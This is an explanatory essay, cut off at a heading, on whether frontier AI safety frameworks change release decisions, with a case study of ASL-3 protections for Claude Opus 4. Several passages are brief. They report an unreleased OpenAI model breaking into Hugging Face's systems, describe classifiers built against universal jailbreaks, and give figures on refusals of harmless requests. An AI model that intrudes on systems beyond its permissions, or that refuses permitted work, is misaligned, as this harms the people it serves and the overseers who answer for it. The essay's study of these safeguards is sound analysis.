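# Do frontier AI safety frameworks change deployment decisions? The evidence from precautionary classifications, withheld models and missing system cards

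## Safety frameworks, system cards and the charge of checkbox compliance

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities an AI company looks for in its frontier models and what it will do when it finds one. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

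The frameworks deal with very large harms and leave smaller ones to other policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and models that act autonomously. Companies differ on how often they test and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. As a last resort, some commit to deleting a dangerous model, while others commit only to pausing its development.

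The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with a safety framework in its November 2025 update, a number that had more than doubled within the year.

### How a framework works

The core of a framework is an if-then rule. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. The rule has four parts: a capability threshold, an evaluation, a required safeguard and a release decision.

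Suppose a company is about to release a new model. Under its safety framework, the threshold for hacking is the ability to break into a hospital's computer network without human help. Staff build 20 imitation hospital networks to test the model and agree beforehand that five successful break-ins will count as a warning. The model breaks into eight, so the framework requires safeguards. The company builds a filter to block requests for help with attacks, and it tightens security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Outside testers then spend two weeks trying to get past the filter. If they fail, the company releases the model. If they succeed, it delays the release to repair the filter, or releases the model only to customers it trusts.

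Now suppose that the model had got into four networks, and that on the last afternoon an engineer found a better prompt that gets it into two more. The company can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. It can run more tests, or it can treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply the safeguards. The second option is called a precautionary classification, and several of the best-known decisions under real frameworks took this form.

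Real companies face the same difficulty, because a test only shows what the testers managed to get out of a model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it bases the final determination on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including test scores. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead asked its staff for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. These approaches make sense given how crude the tests are, but they depend heavily on the judgment of the people applying them.

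### What the levels mean

OpenAI defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
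| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

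The High and Critical thresholds also have different consequences. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must secure it during development and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. If the model reaches High in cyber capability, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself misbehaving when OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale, even before any customer is involved. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text doesn't list any Critical safeguards and instead requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some.

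Anthropic built its scheme around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The label originally covered both models and protections, but since October 2024 it has meant only a set of protections, which Anthropic matches to a capability threshold. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 is the stricter tier that Anthropic first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

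A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. One of these applies to AI that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of weapons, and the other to AI that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new kinds. A third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The fourth covers the automation of research, above all AI research. Anthropic now uses ASL labels only for the protections it already has, and no longer promises to meet its full recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

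Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them separately for each area of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Under its framework, a model that reaches one of these levels requires a stronger response. Despite the similar name, the levels for weapons and cyberattacks are therefore closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical threshold.

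### Who decides

OpenAI staff first compile a model's test results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows, and the group recommends deployment, further testing or stronger protection.

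The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, approves or rejects them and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. This is a real check, but it depends on the board choosing to use it.

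Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance, after approving a risk assessment. However, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve if Anthropic's argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Google DeepMind likewise leaves approval to internal governance bodies. None of the three frameworks requires outside approval before a model is released.

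### System cards and the promises behind them

Outsiders see this process mainly through the system card, the report that a company publishes on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Google calls it a model card. The card typically describes the dangerous-capability tests and their results, how the model behaved under attack, and which thresholds the company has concluded the model reached.

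OpenAI's framework commits it to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each of the three areas, and its reasons for deploying the model. For a model beyond High, it must also publish information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. The framework refers to "major deployments", but in the post announcing it, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to publish findings "with each frontier model release". A modest upgrade to an existing model could meet one description but not the other.

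Since February 2026 Anthropic has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which accompanies a particular release, the report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. It must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

The first of the two sets of public promises that led to these documents came in July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to publish a report with every significant new model more powerful than those available at the time, covering its capabilities, limits and the safety evaluations they had carried out. This commitment is the closest thing to a common origin for the duty to publish a system card.

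At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information.

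Neither set of promises carries a penalty of its own, but since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has allowed the state to penalise a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. Companies have responded by publishing more documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also handles its legal duties in documents separate from the RSP.

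### The charge and the reply

Critics suspect that much of this is checkbox compliance, in which a company completes the paperwork and then releases the same model, on the same date and in the same form, as it would have without a framework. The company that wants to sell the model also writes the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and judges its own safeguards, against a standard such as "sufficiently minimize" that no outsider can measure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and gave low marks. They found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. The newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI does not state how sure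 it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year covers procedure, not substantive outcomes. When Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the RSP, one lapse it reported was a round of evaluations that finished three days late, and its remedy was to lengthen the interval from three months to six. The safeguards themselves are weak evidence that frameworks change decisions, because a firm that fears lawsuits, bad publicity and industrial espionage would want filters and tight security anyway.

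Parts of the charge of checkbox compliance are overstated. Stelling and colleagues themselves acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. In the same self-review, Anthropic also admitted a substantive fault: some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

The main reply to this charge is that some launches visibly changed. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger protections during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to be put there, and said that this required stronger safeguards. Later that autumn, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding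 back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet the company's safety standards. Unlike paperwork, filters that turn away paying customers and decisions to withhold models cost companies money.

A company can make a costly decision for reasons other than its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its rules in the summer of 2026, after Astra came near the Critical threshold and, around the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then added monitoring that raises computing costs by roughly 20%. A company with no framework might have added the same monitoring after such a break-in.

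The same doubt applies to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered critics by listing choices he regards as costly, including aggressive filtering of biology requests and the delay of its Mythos model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that these choices had substantial costs, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. The test therefore has to be whether a framework made a company decide differently than it would have without one, not just whether the company did something expensive and cited its framework.

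## What would show that a framework changed a decision

A framework binds if the company would have decided differently without it. Nobody can observe an OpenAI with the same model, test results and competitors that never published a framework, so any judgment about whether a framework binds is an estimate.

Political scientists have the same difficulty with treaties. Like AI companies, governments largely write their own rules, and they keep most of the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that this record is poor evidence of what treaties can do, because most treaties require only modest changes. They imagined a school district that cuts rehearsals by 75% and finds that its orchestras still make no more mistakes than a rival district's. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, so the mistake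 count doesn't show that the cuts were harmless.

Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggested estimating what states would have done from the situation at the time of signing, or from the trend before it. The same method works, roughly, for AI companies. If a company already had a filter on biology questions when it wrote a framework requiring one, the requirement has no depth, even if the company complies with it perfectly.

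The error can be large. States that sign Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. An earlier study had found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose such restrictions, but von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, showed that much of the change came before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before signing, and the Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had largely stopped restricting payments. After correcting for the unobserved factors that lead states to sign, von Stein concluded that the commitment had little constraining power. A published reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputes the statistics and adds that a treaty can both screen and constrain. By the same reasoning, frameworks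 may well come from the more cautious companies and still make them more cautious than they would otherwise be.

The answer also depends on what we imagine removing along with the framework. Without a framework, a company might never have run the test that revealed a danger, so a framework can change a decision by producing the knowledge behind it. It can also change what a company does long before a launch. If engineers spend six months building a filter because they expect the next model to cross a threshold, the model may launch on time, and the framework will seem to have had no effect.

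### Four questions

Four questions help to judge any particular episode:

1. Did the framework's text call for the decision?
2. Did the decision cost the company something?
3. Would the company have done it anyway?
4. Can an outsider check?

The relevant text is the version in force on the day of the decision, which may differ from the one now on the company's website. In the earlier example, an imaginary company's model broke into eight of 20 hospital networks. If the company's framework required a filter after five break-ins, that result made the filter mandatory. If the framework only required leadership to weigh the evidence, whether to add a filter was up to leadership. Real frameworks often leave this unclear. Bengio and colleagues observe that many thresholds are implicit, meaning that they show up in the company's response, such as a delay or closer monitoring, and aren't based on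 measurable evidence of harm. An outsider can't tell whether such a threshold led to the response or the company chose the response first.

A company can also do more than its framework requires. If the framework required a filter and the company withheld the model altogether, the framework explains only part of the decision, and the company must have had another reason for going further.

Cost matters because a company will take a cheap step whether or not its framework constrains it. But companies also spend money on their reputations. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the example of a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner. The famous name can attract grants and brighter students, although the university gets less teaching per dollar. An AI company might likewise accept an expensive safeguard for its reputation with regulators or recruits.

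A framework is binding if the company would have acted differently without it. Three comparisons can help show this. The first is with the company's plans before the test results came in, such as a launch date that it then moved. The second is with its conduct before it had a framework. The third is with a competitor that had a similar model and a different rule. If the competitor released its model without the safeguard in the same month, market conditions alone did not force the safeguard. None of these comparisons fully isolates the framework's effect. Competitors, for example, differ in much besides their frameworks.

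Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale and can try to get past its filters, but they usually can't see the internal test results or the discussion that followed. The most useful evidence is a document dated before the decision, a report by outside testers with substantial access, or testimony from someone who would face consequences for lying. A company's own explanation, published afterwards, deserves less weight because the company benefits from crediting its framework even if it decided for other reasons. Without other evidence, that explanation may be true but is unconfirmed.

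### Effects from weak to strong

The effects that a framework might have on a release run from a label to no release at all.

| Effect | What changes | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| A label | The company announces that the model has reached a threshold, or may have | It costs almost nothing and can advertise how capable the model is |
| Added safeguards | The model comes out on time with filters, monitoring or tighter security | Fear of lawsuits and theft justifies many of the same measures |
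| A delay | The model comes out later than planned | Software is often late, and companies seldom publish their planned dates |
| Restricted access | Only selected customers get the model, or its riskiest functions | The company may lack the computing power for a wide launch |
| No release | The company keeps the model to itself or abandons it | The model may be too weak or too expensive to sell |

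The table ranks effects by how much a company typically gives up, so neighbouring effects can change places in particular cases. For example, a filter that turns away a tenth of a company's paying biologists may cost more than a week's delay. A high rank also doesn't prove that the framework caused the effect. A company may drop a model for purely commercial reasons, and it may add a lower-ranked filter only because its framework required one.

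### Rival causes

Besides commercial reasons, the same decisions could result from fear of bad publicity, legal exposure, a government request, a recent incident or strong beliefs among the company's staff.

The effects of publicity and law are difficult to separate from those of the framework, because both can work through it. On the account von Stein examined, governments that sign Article VIII raise expectations that they can't disappoint without damaging their reputation. Similarly, a framework binds a company that holds back a model because it would be embarrassed to break its own published promise, but not one that does so for fear of headlines about a poisoning. Some legal pressure also depends on the framework. California's SB 53 penalizes companies for departing from their published frameworks, whereas victims could sue over a disaster whether or not the company had one.

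Dates help distinguish a framework's effect from a response to an incident. If a company tightens its monitoring a week after a break-in, the break-in is the better explanation unless an earlier document had already planned that monitoring for a model of that capability. In that case, the framework remains a plausible cause. Government requests are harder to trace because officials often make them in private, but the form of the restriction is one clue. A ban on customers from certain countries, for example, looks more like a response to a government's concerns than to a capability threshold.

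Staff conviction is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The people who write a framework usually believe in it, and they might have argued for the same safeguards without it. In von Stein's field the equivalent is political will, which affects both whether a government signs and how it behaves afterwards, and which nobody can measure directly. The best evidence comes from cases where staff disagreed with the framework. If the responsible managers thought a safeguard excessive and applied it only because the framework required it, conviction can't explain the decision. Decisions made after the framework's writers leave offer a similar test, provided that their successors are less committed to it.

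A company might delay a model after a recent break-in when either the break-in or its framework would have been enough to cause the delay. By the definition used here, the framework did not bind, because the company would have made the same decision without it. The framework would still have been useful as a backup, and it might bind the next time, when there is no break-in.

### How much one piece of evidence is worth

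Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence. *Bayesian Reasoning for Qualitative Replication Analysis*, which applies it to case studies, gives it in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are how plausible one explanation is relative to another before and after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Here the first explanation is that the framework binds, and the second is that the company would have made the same decision without it, for any mix of other reasons.

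This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. A reader starts with even odds, a 50% probability that the framework binds. A company then adds a filter to a model near a threshold. If the reader would expect this in 80% of cases when the framework binds and in 50% when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6. The odds become 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 1.6 / 2.6, or about 62%.

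Suppose instead that the company had announced a launch date, its filter failed an outside test that week, and it postponed the launch until the filter passed, while a competitor went ahead with a similar model. Such postponements will be uncommon even under a binding framework, because most filters will be ready in time. If we would expect one in 40% of cases when the framework binds and in 5% when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, and the probability that the framework binds rises to 8 / 9, or 89%. The postponed launch is the less likely of the two events under either explanation, but it is much better evidence because only the likelihood ratio matters.

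If the company adds no filter, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.50 and the probability falls from 50% to 29%. If no launch is postponed, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.95 and the probability falls only to 39%. An essay in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* explains the terms that researchers who study single cases use for these patterns. In a hoop test, an explanation is rejected if it fails, but passing doesn't prove it. In a smoking-gun test, passing strongly supports an explanation, but failing doesn't refute it. The filter resembles a weak hoop test, and the postponed launch resembles a smoking-gun test. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and excludes the others. An internal memo in which a chief executive cancels a launch against their own wishes, and gives the framework as the only reason, would come close to one.

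Readers will disagree about the starting odds. A sceptic who gives the framework a 20% chance of binding would move to 29% after the filter and to 67% after the postponed launch. Fairfield and Charman note that readers who initially find a hypothesis less plausible will demand stronger evidence before accepting it. Arguing about the likelihood ratio is therefore more useful than arguing about the final percentage, because people with different starting odds can still discuss the ratio.

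The ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if knowing about one piece would not make the others more or less surprising. If that holds for a filter and a postponed launch, together they give 1.6 × 8 = 12.8, or 93%. When the same company gives the same reason for the same delay in a blog post, a system card and an interview, the three sources amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

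### The decisions that outsiders never hear about

Companies choose which decisions to announce. They can earn some credit by announcing that they held back a model for safety reasons, but they have no reason to publicise a decision to launch despite a worrying test result. Public examples of restraint therefore probably overstate how often frameworks constrain decisions.

Outsiders can also underestimate a framework's effect. Companies drop many models during development without telling anyone. Some of those models may have failed a safety test, and they would be the strongest evidence in a framework's favour. Outsiders also never hear about the training runs that a team decided not to propose because it knew what the framework would require.

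Selective reporting can greatly weaken evidence that looks strong. In the postponed-launch example, the invented probabilities of postponement were 40% if the framework binds and 5% if it doesn't. If the company makes 20 separate release decisions at those probabilities, the chance of at least one postponement is nearly 100% if the framework binds and about 64% even if it never does. If the company publicises only a postponement, someone who hears of it and knows nothing about the other 19 decisions should therefore use a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 instead of 8. The probability that the framework binds then rises from 50% to 61%, about as far as the filter alone would have moved it.

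The remedy is to ask the four questions about every model on a list that the company did not select, such as all the models it released in a given year. Such a list includes uneventful launches but still misses models that were never released to the public. Anthropic's Risk Reports can narrow that gap because they cover some models used only inside the company.

### Policies without practice and practice without purpose

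The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that many formal structures exist because society regards them as the mark of a properly run organisation, and that adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help. Since these structures often get in the way of the work, organisations resort to decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting daily activity follow practical needs. They make their goals vague, avoid data on their results and make inspection ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan expected this above all where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools. Preventing AI catastrophes fits that description well, because success means that no disaster happens.

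Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, examined large American corporations that came under pressure around 1990 to show that they had their managers under control. Many adopted share buyback programmes, which some carried out and others left largely symbolic. Such a gap between policy and practice need not be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, the gap could be intentional or could simply emerge. An AI company that skips a safety test may likewise be disorganised rather than cynical.

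Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, contrast this gap between policy and practice with a gap between means and ends, which they consider more common and more consequential. In the second case, the organisation carries out its policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, discuss the example of audits, which organisations conduct and even create special units to handle, but which remain only loosely connected to the organisation's main goals.

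Checkbox compliance is a gap between means and ends. The company keeps its promises, but its tests don't inform the release decision, which was their immediate purpose. This differs from a gap between policy and practice, where a company breaks a promise, for example by never publishing a system card it said it would.

According to Bromley and Powell, the gap between means and ends makes internal structures increasingly complex, leads to perpetual reform and diverts resources from core goals. New committees and frequent rewrites of a framework would fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence of such a gap because a conscientious company in a fast-changing field would probably make the same changes.

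Stricter rules may not solve the problem. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, studied voluntary environmental and social standards, where outsiders struggle to see what companies do and what results. Concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives make it harder for companies to adopt a standard in name only. But such rules work badly in complicated and varied situations, so companies may follow them faithfully and still miss the goal. Frontier safety frameworks face the same trade-off. Outsiders can check a test with a score fixed in advance, but the test may soon stop measuring the danger. Since 2024, Anthropic has asked its staff for a broader case, which can cover new dangers but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company met the standard.

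A framework can also change a decision without making the public safer. Suppose a company delays a launch by a month, losing money, to build a filter that its framework requires, and attackers get past the filter on the first day. There is little evidence on whether the measures companies adopt achieve their aims. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme, which found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

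## How Anthropic came to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It launched Opus 4 under ASL-3, a tier it had never used before, and Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protections.

### Why the precaution was a duty

The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff compare the model's help with the online resources available in 2023, assuming an attacker who has funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. Without a fixed date, each new chatbot would be compared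 with those already on sale and would look harmless.

Anthropic had to strengthen its protections unless it could show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even with the better prompting and tools that outsiders might develop in the following months. Staff had to identify the most likely ways of misusing the model and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources couldn't elicit those skills, and forecast how the results might change before the next round of testing. They had to test versions of the model without safety training, because a model can refuse tasks it is able to do.

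If staff could not make this case, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply ASL-3 and check that the model did not need something stronger. The policy allowed deployment only if the model was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. A model of uncertain status therefore could not be deployed under ASL-2, which made the precaution mandatory. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could not rule out the risk from models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

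Anthropic made the decision sound more voluntary in its launch announcement. It wrote that it had "proactively decided" on ASL-3 and that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that the policy requires the higher standard for a model it has not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Both descriptions can be accurate, because ASL-3 was optional while testing continued but compulsory if Anthropic launched the model before the tests had cleared it.

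Anthropic could also have waited to release Opus 4 until it had finished evaluating the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that models near a threshold take longer to assess, and that Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 on the day of the launch. Applying ASL-3 cost money, but it let Anthropic release the model without finishing that work, which may have saved time.

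### The tests that failed to clear the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes how the company reached its decision. The Frontier Red Team tested versions of each model from several points in training, and the final capabilities report included every version's scores. A separate team criticised the red team's findings, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

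Nearly all the published evidence concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results.

The most elaborate test was a trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. Anthropic divided each result by the control group's to get an "uplift" of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous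 model, had an uplift of 1.53.

Anthropic's analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8, and Opus 4 fell below it. Anthropic still judged, reasonably, that the result was too close to the limit to clear the model. An uplift of 2.8 corresponds to an average score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's, and the card gives an uncertainty of 13 points either way. Anthropic would expect significant additional risk at an uplift of 5, but no model could have reached that level in this trial, because a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's.

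Some findings were reassuring. Every participant made critical errors, and a written plan doesn't show whether someone has the laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence to carry it out. Anthropic calls such trials substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models about problems that a weapons developer would face. They set no pass mark and wrote a report on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process, and some improvement in Sonnet 4 but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

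The most concerning results for Opus 4 came from two long virology tasks, in which the model worked as an agent to design a workflow and laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would rule out the capability, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would require more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
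|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8× | 2.53× | 1.70× | 1.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% | Lower than Sonnet 4 |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% | Lower than Sonnet 4 |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
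| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that gets past several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Claude Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 3.7 on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic considers that test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand. The questions with images did not help distinguish the models because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them.

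That second problem is widespread. After the launch, the research organisation Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which asks whether the evaluations justified ASL-3 and quotes Anthropic's reasoning that clearly ruling out the risk was no longer possible. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 but then rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. A test that every new model passes can't show that any of them is safe. Under a rule like Anthropic's, such tests therefore push a company towards stronger safeguards whether or not the danger has grown.

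Even so, Anthropic had unusually good evidence for its time. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed only one human uplift trial, on Claude.

The treatment of Sonnet 4 shows how much depended on judgment. Both its virology scores fell in the middle zone, so those tasks did not rule the capability out. Anthropic still cleared it for ASL-2, citing its smaller uplift in the planning trial and Deloitte's finding that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7. But the trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, and Anthropic still intended to run more tests, though it did not expect them to change the outcome. A strict reader of the policy could argue that Sonnet 4 had not qualified for ASL-2 either.

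### What Anthropic switched on

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. To build them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be acceptable but are close to prohibited ones. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart.

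Anthropic presented the classifiers as a defence against CBRN misuse, but at first they covered only biological weapons, and the company was still considering whether to extend them to some of the others. Opus 4 therefore launched with less new protection against chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons than the label suggests.

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many questions. Anthropic reasoned that building a weapon takes long, repeated assistance, so an attacker who extracts one commonly available fact gains little. Since any filter will miss something, the company added slower, more accurate monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a process for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks. Early testing revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic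 says it found remedies for them. It also exempts some users from the classifiers, since legitimate researchers may need answers they would block.

The other half of ASL-3 protects the model weights, because a thief could run a stolen model without any classifiers. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at the limited speed, which gives the security team a chance to notice. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary.

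### The published cost

Anthropic has disclosed little about the resources that ASL-3 protections required. It reported that the classifiers add "moderate compute overhead" but gave no figure. In its policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of employees, and at launch 5.2% of its staff worked in security and related roles.

The classifiers also block some legitimate questions, though Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. The system card reports that Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.45% for Sonnet 3.7. However, those requests covered subjects such as storing ammunition and recognising forced labour, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for Opus 4 with the classifiers running. The 0.07% figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how often a working biologist was refused.

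The system card reports that the new safeguards raised the share of harmless responses to clearly harmful requests from 98.43% to 98.76%. The change is small because the test covered many subjects besides biology. In biology, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer the model had given without them.

Anthropic reported no delay to the launch.

### Safeguards that came before the evidence

Anthropic's own account supports the objection that the protections were coming anyway. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold to be released under ASL-2, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". If Anthropic meant this literally, it would have applied the classifiers to Opus 4 whatever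 the result of the planning trial.

Anthropic says it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. This makes sense as engineering, because a filter that nobody has attacked is likely to have holes. Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack an early version guarding Sonnet 3.7. But its explanation implies that if the RSP changed anything, it did so in the months before the launch, when staff built safeguards for a threshold they expected a coming model to reach.

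### The narrower security standard

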